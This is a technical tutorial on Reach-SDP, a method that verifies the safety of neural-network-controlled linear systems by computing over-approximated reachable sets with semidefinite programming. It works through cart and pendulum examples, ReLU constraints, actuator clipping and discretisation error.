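# Reach-SDP: computing reachable sets of neural network feedback loops by semidefinite programming

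## Neural network feedback loops and what a reachable set can prove

Reach-SDP is a method for checking the safety of a control system in which a neural network computes the control action. It starts from a set of possible initial states and computes, for each later time step, a region that contains every state the system can then be in. If those regions contain no unsafe states and the last one lies within the target region, the system is safe whichever initial state in the set it starts from, including those nobody simulated. Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) published the method for linear systems in *Reach-SDP*. The method computes the regions using semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation.

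### A cart and its controller

Take a cart on a straight track. Its state x has two entries, the position p and the velocity v, and a motor gives it an acceleration u that stays constant for one second at a time. One second later the state is

p(t+1) = p(t) + v(t) + 0.5 u(t)

v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t)

Control engineers call the physical system under control the plant. Reach-SDP handles plants of the form x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + c with known A, B and c. For the cart, A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), B is the column (0.5, 1), and c is zero. The acceleration can be at most 1 in either direction, the track runs from −5 to 5, and the speed must not exceed 1. (These are the numbers of the first example in the Reach-SDP paper.)

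A common way to steer such a cart is model predictive control, or MPC. At every step a computer solves an optimisation problem to find the accelerations over, say, the next ten steps that bring the cart to rest at the origin at the lowest cost and within the limits. It applies only the first acceleration, measures the new state and solves the problem again. Li and You (2026) explain in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* that solving a new optimisation problem in every sampling interval is a burden for small embedded processors. Engineers can compute the answers in advance, because for a linear plant with linear limits and a quadratic cost the MPC law is piecewise affine, meaning that the state space splits into regions, each with one affine formula for u. But the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps the optimisation covers.

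A neural network is a more compact substitute. Engineers sample many states, solve the MPC problem at each, and train the network on the resulting pairs of state and action. In a rectified linear unit (ReLU) network, each hidden neuron computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z). ReLU networks suit this task because they are piecewise affine, like the MPC law. *Efficient representation and approximation of model predictive control laws via deep learning* (2018) proves that a ReLU network of predetermined size can represent such a law exactly.

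In practice, training only approximates that exact network. Li and You point out that when the MPC action is at a limit, a small error is enough to violate it. Approximation errors can even make the loop unstable. Proofs about the original MPC law therefore do not carry over to the network, and engineers have to analyse the network itself in the feedback loop.

A plant and the network that controls it form a neural network feedback loop. At each step, the network takes in x(t) and outputs u(t), and the plant moves to x(t+1). *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "neural feedback loop" for the same thing, and *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) uses "neural feedback system". If π is the network and f is one full turn of the loop, then x(t+1) = f(x(t)), where f(x) =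 A x + B π(x) + c. The plant is linear, but the ReLUs in π make f nonlinear.

### Reachable sets and the reach-avoid test

Suppose the cart starts with a position between 2.5 and 3 and a velocity between −0.25 and 0.25. Call this rectangle X₀. The forward reachable set R(t) is the set of all states the loop can be in after t steps when it starts anywhere in X₀. A recursion defines it:

R(0) = X₀, and R(t+1) = f(R(t)), the set of all f(x) with x in R(t).

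What the operator of the cart wants to know is whether it comes nearly to rest near the origin within six steps, without leaving the track or speeding. This is a reach-avoid property: every trajectory ends in a goal set and never enters an avoid set. Here the goal set contains the states whose position and velocity both lie within 0.25 of zero, and the avoid set contains everything beyond the track and speed limits. Let N be the horizon, the number of time steps the analysis covers. In terms of reachable sets the property is

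R(N) ⊆ Goal, and R(t) ∩ Avoid(t) = ∅ for t = 0, …, N.

The avoid set may change with time, as with a moving obstacle. Definitions of the "reach" half vary. Akinwande and colleagues accept a loop if each trajectory is in the goal set at some step up to the horizon, whereas Hu and colleagues require each trajectory to be there at the last step. Two tools that use different definitions can therefore give different answers about the same loop and both be correct.

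R(t) usually cannot be computed exactly, so tools compute an over-approximation R̄(t), a set that contains all of R(t), and run the two tests on that. If R̄(t) passes, every state the loop can be in at step t lies outside the avoid set, because it belongs to R(t) and therefore to R̄(t). By the same argument, the final state lies in the goal set. The property then holds for infinitely many initial states at once.

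R̄(t) fails the test if it overlaps the avoid set. A point in the overlap may be a state the loop reaches, or it may lie outside R(t). The test does not distinguish the two cases.

A crude over-approximation can easily produce a false alarm for the cart. Suppose it allows any acceleration from −1 to 1 at every state, whatever the network outputs. After one step, positions range from 1.75 to 3.75 and velocities from −1.25 to 1.25, so the speed test already fails. After two steps, positions range from 0 to 5.5, past the end of the track. Yet the real loop breaks neither limit, since Hu and colleagues used a tighter over-approximation to prove that their trained network takes the cart from this same rectangle to the goal.

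The conservatism of an over-approximation is how much larger it is than the true set, and most of the work in this field goes into reducing it. A failed check is conclusive only if R̄(t) lies wholly inside the avoid set or R̄(N) lies wholly outside the goal set, because every trajectory then violates the property.

Even a passed test applies only to the model at whole time steps. It does not cover what the cart does between steps, or any mismatch between the real cart and the model's A, B and c.

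### Why not simulate, or compute the exact set?

Simulating the loop from sampled initial states cannot by itself prove a property for all of X₀. Even if 10,000 runs from a fine grid all end in the goal, infinitely many initial states remain between the grid points, where the network can switch from one affine formula to another. A proof from samples also needs a bound on how fast the network's output can change between them. Akinwande and colleagues observe that industry relies on sampling because it scales, but that it cannot provide formal guarantees. A single run that enters the avoid set does disprove the property for the model, whereas an over-approximation that overlaps the avoid set does not, so simulation is probably a good next step after a reachability test fails.

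Computing reachable sets exactly can involve a very large number of cases. For each pattern of neurons that output zero, the network is affine, and the loop maps the polygon of states with that pattern to another polygon. R(1) is the union of these polygons. The cart's network has 15 hidden neurons, so there are up to 2¹⁵ = 32,768 patterns in one step and up to 2⁹⁰ sequences of patterns over six steps. Most of them cannot occur with only two state variables, and Hu and colleagues could still plot the cart's exact sets next to their own.

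*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) considers whether some valid input leads to a valid output in a single pass through a network. This question is NP-complete even for networks with one layer, so no known algorithm answers it in polynomial time in all cases.

Repeating the network makes the problem harder still. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, studied what happens when one applies a fixed ReLU network, with at most four neurons per layer, over and over, and they name closed-loop verification of a neural controller as the chief application. They asked whether some point of one box reaches another box within T steps:

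- If the problem statement spells T out in tally marks, so that its length grows with T, the question is NP-complete.
- If T is an ordinary binary number, a short problem statement can demand an enormous number of steps. The question is then NEXP-complete, and any algorithm for it needs exponential time in the worst case.
- With no limit on T the question is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it in every case.

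The proof constructs networks that simulate Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A network trained to brake a cart is unlikely to be one of these, and a given loop may still be easy to analyze, but the worst-case results rule out a general exact method that is always fast. Keeping the network narrow does not avoid the problem, because Bournez and colleagues get the full range of difficulty at width four just by relaxing the limit on the number of steps.

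### Quadratic constraints, multipliers, LMIs and SDPs

Reach-SDP replaces the exact problem with a looser one that standard solvers can handle. A single interval is enough to show how.

A quadratic constraint for a set is a quadratic inequality that holds at every point of the set. For the interval from −1 to 1, one such constraint is 1 − x² ≥ 0, which holds only on that interval. Another is 4 − x² ≥ 0, which is looser because it also holds at some points outside the interval. Nonlinear functions also have quadratic constraints, which hold for every input-output pair. For example, if a ReLU maps z to y, then y² = zy, because y is either 0 or z.

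We can write such a constraint as wᵀP w ≥ 0, where w is the column vector (x, 1) and P is a symmetric matrix. For the interval, P has −1 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The 1 in w lets the constraint include linear and constant terms.

Now use the constraint to prove an upper bound x ≤ b on the interval. The best b is obviously 1, so it will be easy to see whether the method works. Multiply the constraint by a number λ ≥ 0, called a multiplier, and look for values of λ and b such that

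b − x − λ(1 − x²) ≥ 0 for every real x.

If x lies in the interval, λ(1 − x²) is not negative, so b − x cannot be negative either, and the bound holds. If x lies outside, the inequality implies nothing about the bound, which does no harm. The gain is that "for every x in the set" has become "for every real x", and that is a condition on a matrix alone. The left side equals λx² − x + (b − λ), or wᵀM w with

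M = [ λ, −1/2 ; −1/2, b − λ ]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. This expression is nonnegative for every x exactly when M has no negative eigenvalue.

A linear matrix inequality, or LMI, is the condition that a symmetric matrix, whose entries depend affinely on the unknowns, has no negative eigenvalue. (Hu and colleagues reverse the sign and require no positive eigenvalue.) A semidefinite program, or SDP, minimises a linear or other convex function subject to LMIs. Here the SDP minimises b over the unknowns λ and b.

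This SDP is small enough to solve by hand. M is positive semidefinite when λ and b − λ are nonnegative and λ(b − λ) ≥ 1/4, which means b ≥ λ + 1/(4λ). Setting λ = 1 gives a bound of 1.25 and λ = 2 gives 2.125, both valid but loose. The smallest bound is b = 1, at λ = 1/2, and it is exact. A solver finds λ and b together. A poor choice of λ loosens the bound but doesn't make it false, so the method is safe even when the solver stops before reaching the best value, provided the values it returns actually satisfy the LMI.

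Control theorists call this device the S-procedure. Each constraint has its own multiplier, which must be nonnegative if the constraint is an inequality but may have either sign if it is an equation, like y² = zy. With a single quadratic constraint that holds strictly somewhere, as in the example, the S-procedure gives the best bound. With several constraints, there may be no multipliers that certify the best bound, and the smallest b in the SDP is then too large. A loop with a neural network has many constraints, so the bound computed for it can be conservative.

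Reach-SDP combines the constraints for the current set, the constraints for the neurons and the plant equation in one matrix, and b becomes the position of one face of the next set. LMIs rarely have closed-form solutions, but Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1993) reported in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory* that numerical methods solve them very efficiently. This is because the problems are convex, so every local minimum is also a global one and a solver doesn't have to search through the on-off patterns of the neurons.

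### Where the method came from

Quadratic constraints come from robust control, where engineers used them to describe the nonlinear, time-varying or uncertain parts of a system. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, applied them to neural networks in isolation. They replaced the activation functions with the quadratic inequalities those functions obey, then used a linear matrix inequality (LMI) to test whether all outputs for a given input set stay in a safe set. All three later wrote the Reach-SDP paper with Hu.

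Other groups had by then analyzed the closed loop with different methods. In *Verisig*, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) used the fact that the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function, solves a quadratic differential equation. This let them rewrite the network as a hybrid system, which mixes continuous motion with discrete jumps, and apply existing reachability tools to the network and plant together. They described their paper as the first to verify closed-loop properties of systems with deep networks as controllers. The method works for sigmoid and tanh networks but not for ReLU networks.

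Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, covered the ReLU case. At each control step they fitted a polynomial to the network over the current set and rigorously bounded the error. The range of the network's output is not enough on its own, because it discards the link between each state and its own action, as the crude box for the cart did above. In their test on a benchmark with four state variables and a 300-neuron controller, an analysis that kept only the output range broke down after 2 control steps, while the polynomial version continued past 20.

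A few months later, *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) extended the polynomial idea to any network whose output changes at a bounded rate, whatever its activation functions. It used Bernstein polynomials, which can approximate any continuous function on a box to any desired accuracy. The resulting sets were about as tight as those of the two earlier tools, or tighter, but took longer to compute.

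All three methods accept nonlinear plants in continuous time. Reach-SDP handles only linear plants in discrete time, which allows it to treat the whole step as a convex problem. Hu and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, it was the first method based on convex optimisation for the reachability of neural network feedback loops. Scaling was difficult for all of these methods and still is. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) call scalability the central obstacle to verifying loops with nonlinear plants.

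## Writing the plant, the controller and the actuator limits in the required form

The cart needed no preparation, because its equations were already linear and in discrete time. Most physical systems do need it, and any mistake made here undermines the guarantee. Hu and colleagues require the following:

- The plant is linear and in discrete time, like the cart, but A, B and c may change from step to step as long as they are known.
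- The controller is a feedforward, fully connected network that takes in the whole state. Hu and colleagues work out the details for ReLUs, but the same framework covers sigmoid and tanh.
- Each control input has its own lower and upper limit. Limits that tie several inputs together, such as a cap on the total thrust of two engines, fall outside the method.
- The initial set is an ellipsoid or a polytope, which is a region with flat faces, such as a box.

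Some mismatches with the required form can be removed by changing the network's first layer. If the controller tracks a reference r, its input is x − r and its first layer computes W(x − r) + b. This equals Wx + (b − Wr), so we only need to replace the bias b with b − Wr. *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Gates, Newton and Gatsis, 2023) treats the reference values of a power network this way. If the sensors measure Cx instead of x, we replace W with WC.

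### Clipping as two extra layers

If a network asks for an acceleration of 1.7 from a motor that can deliver at most 1, the cart gets 1. The loop therefore contains a clip between the network and the plant. Hu and colleagues build this clip from two ReLUs per control input, which lets the solver treat it like the rest of the network. Let r now be the raw output of the network, and u_min and u_max the limits. The two layers are

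v = max(r − u_min, 0) + u_min

u = −max(u_max − v, 0) + u_max

The first layer raises anything below the lower limit, and the second lowers anything above the upper limit. With limits of −1 and 1 they give:

| Raw output r | v = max(r + 1, 0) − 1 | u = −max(1 − v, 0) + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 2.7 − 1 = 1.7 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| −2.3 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −2 + 1 = −1 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 − 1 = 0.4 | −0.6 + 1 = 0.4 |

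Many software tools accept only plain ReLU layers, with no constant added after the ReLU. Gates and colleagues write the clip for these tools as z₁ = max(r − u_min, 0), z₂ = max(u_max − u_min − z₁, 0) and u = u_max − z₂. With u_min = −1 and u_max = 1, r = 1.7 gives z₁ = 2.7, z₂ = 0 and u = 1, while r = −2.3 gives z₁ = 0, z₂ = 2 and u = −1.

The layers reproduce the clip exactly for any single state. But Everett and colleagues warn that they can make the computed sets more conservative, because the analysis has to relax two more ReLUs per control input. Bounding the controller's raw output over the current set first can show whether both layers are needed. If the output cannot fall below the lower limit anywhere in that set, the first layer can be removed, and if it cannot exceed the upper limit, the second can be removed.

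The extra layers belong in the model only if the actuator or a line of code clips the control input in the real loop. If the bare network must meet the limit by itself, adding these layers hides the violations the analysis should find.

### Linearising a pendulum without losing the guarantee

Hu and colleagues leave nonlinear plants to future work. A few become exactly linear after a change of input variables, as their quadrotor does. For the rest, the usual sound approach is to replace the plant by a linear one and account for the difference:

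1. Choose a region of states in which the linear model is to hold.
2. Choose the linear model.
3. Bound the difference between the two models, called the remainder, over the whole region.
4. Add the remainder to the linear model as a disturbance w, which may take any value within the bound at every step.

Take a pendulum balancing upright on a motor. Its state consists of the angle θ from the vertical, in radians, and the angular velocity ω. Gravity pulls it away from the vertical with an angular acceleration of (g/l) sin θ, where g/l = 9.81 for a rod one metre long, and the motor adds u. With a step of 0.1 s, a simple discrete-time model is

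θ(t+1) = θ(t) + 0.1 ω(t)

ω(t+1) = ω(t) + 0.981 sin θ(t) + 0.1 u(t)

The only nonlinear term is the sine. Let the region be all states with |θ| ≤ 0.3, about 17 degrees, and replace sin θ by θ. The error is at most |θ|³/6, the size of the next term in the Taylor series, and so at most 0.3³/6 = 0.0045. Multiplying by 0.981 gives a velocity error of at most about 0.0044 per step. The linear model is then

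ω(t+1) = ω(t) + 0.981 θ(t) + 0.1 u(t) + w(t), with |w(t)| ≤ 0.0044.

Within the region, every step of the nonlinear model is also a step of the linear model for some allowed w. Any set that contains all the successors in the linear model therefore also contains those in the nonlinear model.

Without w, the sets enclose the states of a different pendulum, and the true state can lie just outside them, even though 0.0044 looks negligible. The error also carries into the next step, where the unstable pendulum can amplify it.

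The linear model does not have to be the tangent at zero, since any slope is sound if the bound on the remainder is correct. Replacing sin θ by 0.98875 θ spreads the error more evenly over the region and reduces its maximum from 0.0045 to 0.00113. This shrinks the disturbance in the velocity to about a quarter of its previous size without adding computation for the solver.

If the plant is also nonlinear in u, the region has to include a range of control inputs. The actuator limits supply one.

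### Enlarging the faces of the next set

For each face of the next set, the user fixes a direction a, and the solver finds a number b such that a·x(t+1) ≤ b for every successor state. A disturbance adds a·w to the left side. The worst case takes the upper limit of each w_k where a_k is positive and the lower limit where a_k is negative, so the new bound is

b + Σₖ max(a_k w_k,min, a_k w_k,max).

If every disturbance is symmetric, with |w_k| ≤ w̄_k, the amount added to each face's bound is Σₖ |a_k| w̄_k. For the pendulum, w acts only on the velocity, so the bound on the angle, with direction (1, 0), does not change, and the bounds for (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1) all grow by 0.0044. This addition is no larger than necessary, because w may take any value in its range at any state. The conservatism comes from the earlier modeling step, which allowed the worst remainder at every angle.

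Everett and colleagues also include worst-case noise in each face bound, but their printed formula has an error that should be corrected in code. It uses the sign of a·B to select the noise limits. The noise doesn't pass through B, so the formula should use the signs of the entries of a instead. Suppose both noises range from −1 to 1, a = (1, −1), and a·B is negative. The correct amount to add is 2, but the printed formula uses the lower limit for both noises and adds −1 + 1 = 0, which places the face too far in.

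This shortcut works only for sets with flat faces, because adding a box of disturbances to an ellipsoid does not give an ellipsoid. For an ellipsoid, we can add the disturbance w to the variables in the solver's matrix and bound it with its own quadratic constraint, here 0.0044² − w² ≥ 0.

Sensor noise needs different treatment because it changes the network's input, and the network may amplify it. Shifting the faces by the size of the noise would therefore not be sound.

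### When a set leaves the region

The bound of 0.0044 is valid only for angles up to 0.3. At an angle of 0.35, the sine error is 0.0071 and the velocity error is 0.0070, which is well above the bound. If the computed set R̄(t) contains such an angle, the next set and all later ones may miss states that the pendulum can reach. Those sets then do not prove safety, even if they are small and do not touch the avoid set.

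The remedy is to check that R̄(t) lies in the region before computing R̄(t+1). This is not circular, because the validity of each set depends only on earlier sets. If the initial set lies in the region, R̄(1) is valid. If R̄(1) also lies in the region, R̄(2) is valid, and so on up to the horizon. The first set that extends outside the region is still valid, since it was computed from a set inside the region, but the analysis cannot continue from it without a new error bound. A larger region gives a new bound, but a looser one. For angles up to 0.4, the sine error can reach 0.0107, more than twice as much as before.

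It is often better to choose a new linear model at every step, which the method allows because A, B and c may vary with time. The set R̄(t) is known before the step begins, so it can be used as the region. Suppose it contains angles from 0.2 to 0.3. The tangent at 0.25 is 0.2474 + 0.9689 (θ − 0.25), and its error over that range is below 0.0004, less than a tenth of the original bound. The constant part of the tangent goes into c(t).

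### Varying the matrix instead of adding a disturbance

The additive disturbance allows a velocity error of 0.0044 even when the pendulum is upright, where the true error is zero. A linear parameter-varying (LPV) model, whose matrices depend on a parameter that can change at every step within a known range, avoids this. Shah and Cortés (2025) use the underlying idea to design controllers in *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops*. They write a nonlinear function f(x) as a matrix Δ(x) times x, then ignore how Δ depends on x and allow every matrix in a set that contains all values of Δ over the region. They accept the resulting conservatism in exchange for a convex problem.

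For the pendulum, let ρ = sin θ / θ, with ρ = 1 at θ = 0. Then

ω(t+1) = ω(t) + 0.981 ρ θ(t) + 0.1 u(t)

holds exactly, and ρ lies between 0.985 and 1 as long as |θ| ≤ 0.3. For a given state and control, a·x(t+1) changes linearly with ρ, so its largest value occurs at one end of the range. It is enough to bound each face once with ρ = 0.985 and once with ρ = 1, and keep the larger result. Gates and colleagues apply the same convexity argument to multi-agent plants with uncertain matrices.

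The LPV model is tighter than the additive model only when |θ| is below about 0.15 rad. It bounds sin θ to an interval of width 0.015 |θ|, which shrinks to zero at the vertical, while the additive model with slope 0.98875 has a constant width of about 0.0023. Each additional uncertain parameter doubles the number of corners to check in the LPV model, which favours the additive form.

In *Reachability Set Analysis of Closed-Loop Nonlinear Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Sadeghzadeh and Garoche (2022) combine a linear parameter-varying (LPV) model of a nonlinear plant with local sector bounds on the neurons, and compute the reachable sets by semidefinite programming. A sector bound keeps the ratio of a neuron's output to its input between two numbers. For tanh, the ratio lies between 0 and 1 over all inputs, but between 0.76 and 1 if the input stays between −1 and 1. The narrower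 sector rules out more input-output pairs that the neuron cannot produce.

Passing intervals through the network's layers, starting from a set of admissible states, gives local bounds on the inputs each neuron can receive. *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction–Diffusion PDEs* (2026) uses this procedure to obtain constraints that hold whenever the state is in the admissible set. So the approach of Sadeghzadeh and Garoche depends on a region twice, once for the plant and once for the neurons.

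Sadeghzadeh and Garoche demonstrate the method on one numerical example and, after comparing it with some existing methods, conclude that it "may potentially lead to less conservative results". A single example is weak evidence for other plants. Their *Reachability Analysis of Linear Parameter-Varying Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) treats plants that are already in LPV form.

A quadratic constraint can also describe the plant's nonlinearity, as it does for a neuron. If s = sin θ and |θ| ≤ 0.3, then (θ − s)(s − 0.985 θ) ≥ 0, and s can enter the solver's matrix as an extra variable. *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) uses related constraints for nonlinearities and time delays in the plant, but to prove stability. For polynomial plants, Everett and colleagues replace products of states with new variables and bound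 the result with a semidefinite relaxation.

### From continuous time to samples

The pendulum model above comes from Euler's method, which holds the velocity and the acceleration at their initial values for the whole step. A real pendulum speeds up as it falls. For a linear plant whose control input stays constant between samples, an arrangement called zero-order hold, the matrix exponential gives the exact discrete-time model. For the linearised pendulum it is

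θ(t+1) = 1.0495 θ(t) + 0.1016 ω(t) + 0.0050 u(t)

ω(t+1) = 0.9971 θ(t) + 1.0495 ω(t) + 0.1016 u(t)

If the pendulum is released from rest at 0.25 rad with the motor off, Euler's method puts it at 0.250 rad and 0.245 rad/s after one step, while the exact linear model puts it at 0.262 rad and 0.249 rad/s. Euler's angle is off by 0.012 rad, and the disturbance w does not allow for any error in the angle. An analysis that accounts for the sine remainder correctly but treats Euler's method as exact can therefore still compute a reachable set that excludes the pendulum's true state.

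The fix is to use the exact matrices and let the remainder act throughout the step. Replacing sin θ by θ changes the angular acceleration by at most 0.044 while |θ| ≤ 0.3. Over 0.1 s, this moves the angle by at most 0.00023 and the velocity by at most 0.0045, which replace the earlier bounds of 0 and 0.0044. The new bounds require the angle to stay within 0.3 during the whole step, so checking the angle only at the sampling instants is no longer enough.

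The cart's model is exact when the acceleration is constant during each step. Euler's method would drop the term 0.5 u(t) from the position, causing an error of up to half a unit per step. Gates and colleagues also use zero-order hold, with steps of 0.1 s for a platoon of vehicles. But they also hold the state of the vehicle in front constant between samples, although it keeps changing. Their discrete model therefore only approximates the continuous platoon, and they do not enlarge their reachable sets to account for the difference.

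Software computes the matrix exponential only approximately, but the error is easy to bound. *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (2014) truncates the power series after a chosen number of terms and derives an explicit error bound, so that discretisation cannot invalidate a safety result. Euler's method truncates the same series after the first power. For the pendulum, stopping after the eighth power leaves an error of less than three millionths in the matrix. Nonlinear plants need numerical integration, and *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) points to validated solvers, which return the solution and a bound on the integration error that can be included in w.

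Even with exact matrices, the analysis does not cover the time between samples. Suppose the track ends at 5, the cart is at 4.95 with velocity 0.4, and the controller applies −0.8. One second later the cart is again at 4.95, now moving backwards at 0.4. Both samples lie on the track, but half a second after the first, the cart was at 5.05.

For this cart, a small margin on the sampled positions is enough to keep it on the track between samples. Under a constant acceleration u, the position differs from the straight line between two consecutive samples by at most |u|/8, or 0.125 at full power. The cart therefore cannot leave the track if every sampled position lies within 4.875 of the centre. The speed needs no margin, since it changes linearly during each step.

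Other plants may need a set for each whole interval. *Efficient reachability analysis of parametric linear hybrid systems with time-triggered transitions* (2020) over-approximates the states in successive time intervals instead of at single instants. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) reduces the computation for such an analysis by adapting the time step to the property under test. Neither method on its own includes a neural network. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* presents a sound analysis for a continuous-time plant under a discrete-time network, and *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems* (2021) keeps the plant as a nonlinear differential equation. The tool from the 2021 paper was the first to analyse every benchmark problem in an annual competition for such systems. Such a tool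 is a better choice than Reach-SDP when the motion between samples matters and no simple margin is available.

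## Building the semidefinite program for one time step

Once the plant, the network and the clip are in the required form, Reach-SDP can compute the next set R̄(t+1) from the current set R̄(t). If R̄(t+1) is a polytope, Reach-SDP solves one semidefinite program per face. Each program keeps the face's direction a fixed and finds the smallest b for which it can certify a·x(t+1) ≤ b. This is the method used earlier to bound x on an interval, with more constraints.

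### A loop with one state and one neuron

Our example is the loop x(t+1) = x(t) − ½ReLU(x(t)) on the interval [−1, 1]. With y for ReLU(x) and x⁺ for the next state, the update is x⁺ = x − ½y. The loop halves positive states and leaves negative ones unchanged, so the true range of x⁺ is [−1, 0.5].

Bounding the controller and the plant separately gives a much larger range. The control input −½y lies between −0.5 and 0, the state lies between −1 and 1, and adding the two intervals gives [−1.5, 1]. The upper end combines x = 1 with y = 0, which never occur together.

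To prove that x⁺ ≤ 0.5, we have to show that 0.5 − x + ½y is never negative. It can be rewritten as

0.5 − x + ½y = ½(y − x) + ¼(1 − x²) + ¼(1 − x)².

The term y − x is nonnegative because a ReLU's output is never below its input. The term 1 − x² is nonnegative because x lies in the interval, and (1 − x)² is nonnegative because it is a square. So the bound holds, with multipliers ½ and ¼.

For the lower bound, let p = x + 1. Then

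1 + x − ½y = ½(1 − x²) + ½(xy − y²) + ½(p² − py + y²).

The term xy − y² is zero because y is either 0 or x. The last bracket equals (p − ½y)² + ¾y², so it is nonnegative for all x and y. Hence x⁺ ≥ −1, and both bounds are exact. The proof depends on the equation y² = xy, because the constraints y ≥ x and y ≥ 0 only bound y from below. On their own, they would allow y = 100 and a next state near −50.

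Reach-SDP proves every bound with an identity like these two, in which the gap b − a·x⁺ equals a weighted sum of constraints plus a remainder that is nonnegative everywhere. For a real network nobody could find the weights by hand, so the solver finds them. The LMI is the condition that the remainder is nonnegative.

### Constraints for the current set

Suppose R̄(t) is the polytope of all x with Hx ≤ h, where each row of H is the direction of one face. The slack of face i, sᵢ = hᵢ − Hᵢx, is nonnegative inside the polytope. So is the product of any two slacks, which is quadratic in x. On the interval above, the slacks are 1 − x and 1 + x, and their product is 1 − x². With a multiplier Γᵢⱼ ≥ 0 on each product, the sum is

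Σ Γᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ = (x, 1)ᵀ P (x, 1), with P = [ HᵀΓH, −HᵀΓh ; −hᵀΓH, hᵀΓh ].

Hu and colleagues allow any symmetric Γ with nonnegative entries, while Fazlyab and colleagues also set its diagonal to zero. This loses nothing, because the diagonal entries multiply the squares sᵢ², which are nonnegative whether or not x is in the set. With a zero diagonal, a polytope with m faces has m(m − 1)/2 multipliers.

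A box can be described by a smaller set of constraints, with one product per coordinate. The cart's initial rectangle then has two constraints, (p − 2.5)(3 − p) ≥ 0 for the position p and (v + 0.25)(0.25 − v) ≥ 0 for the velocity v. The full polytope form adds four products that mix position and velocity, such as (3 − p)(0.25 − v) ≥ 0. These require four more multipliers and can tighten the bound but never loosen it.

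The products describe a bounded polytope exactly, but an unbounded region may need additional constraints. For example, the quadrant x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0 has only one product, x₁x₂ ≥ 0, which also holds throughout the opposite quadrant.

An ellipsoid needs only one constraint and one multiplier. If R̄(t) contains all x with ‖Gx + g‖ ≤ 1, then for any μ ≥ 0

μ(1 − ‖Gx + g‖²) = (x, 1)ᵀ P (x, 1), with P = μ[ −GᵀG, −Gᵀg ; −gᵀG, 1 − gᵀg ].

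Hu and colleagues use this form for a quadrotor whose state consists of three positions and three velocities. The initial ellipsoid has half-widths of 0.05 in each position and 0.01 in each velocity, so G is diagonal with entries 20, 20, 20, 100, 100 and 100. The vector g is −G times the centre of the ellipsoid.

### Constraints for the ReLUs

Let z be the input of a ReLU and y its output. Reach-SDP uses four kinds of constraint:

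| Constraint | Term in the sum | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| y ≥ z | ν(y − z) | ν ≥ 0 |
| y ≥ 0 | ηy | η ≥ 0 |
| y² = zy | λ(zy − y²) | λ of either sign |
| Slope between neurons i and j | λᵢⱼ[(yᵢ − yⱼ)(zᵢ − zⱼ) − (yᵢ − yⱼ)²] | λᵢⱼ ≥ 0 |

For a single neuron, the constraints y ≥ z, y ≥ 0 and y² = zy describe the ReLU exactly. The equation allows only y = 0 or y = z, and the inequalities select the larger of the two.

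A wrong sign in the code can produce a false proof. Suppose ν may be negative in the one-neuron loop. With ν = −1 and η = ½,

x − ½y = −(y − x) + ½y,

and the solver would return x⁺ ≥ 0. But the state −1 stays at −1. The algebra is correct, and the error lies in counting −(y − x) as nonnegative.

The slope constraint links two neurons. The slope between any two points on the graph of the ReLU is at least 0 and at most 1. If zᵢ ≥ zⱼ, then yᵢ − yⱼ is at least 0 and at most zᵢ − zⱼ, so both factors of (yᵢ − yⱼ)[(zᵢ − zⱼ) − (yᵢ − yⱼ)] are nonnegative. If zᵢ < zⱼ, both factors are nonpositive. The product is therefore nonnegative in both cases.

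Two identical neurons show what the slope constraint adds. If both receive the same input x between −1 and 1, their outputs are always equal, so the difference d = y₁ − y₂ is zero. Without the slope constraint, the best upper bound on d is 0.5, even though the other constraints describe each neuron exactly. With it, the bound can come as close to zero as the solver's precision allows. Because z₁ = z₂, the constraint reduces to −d² ≥ 0. With a multiplier λ₁₂ > 0, proving d ≤ b requires b − d + λ₁₂d² to be nonnegative for every d, which holds when b ≥ 1/(4λ₁₂). A multiplier of 100 gives a bound of 0.0025. Trained networks rarely contain exact duplicates, but neurons with similar weights are common enough for the constraint to be useful.

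### Why the pairwise constraints are valid here

Similar pairwise multipliers turned out to be wrong in LipSDP, a related method that bounds how fast a network's output can change with its input. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, gave a counterexample. LipSDP compares the network at two different inputs, so its constraints involve the change in each neuron between them. Suppose the input of neuron 1 rises from −1.5 to 0 while the input of neuron 2 rises from 0 to 1. The inputs change by 1.5 and 1, and the outputs by 0 and 1. Putting these changes into the slope expression gives

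(0 − 1)(1.5 − 1) − (0 − 1)² = −1.5,

which is negative, so the constraint fails. (Their expression is twice this one. It should come to −3, not the −2 they print, but the sign is what counts.)

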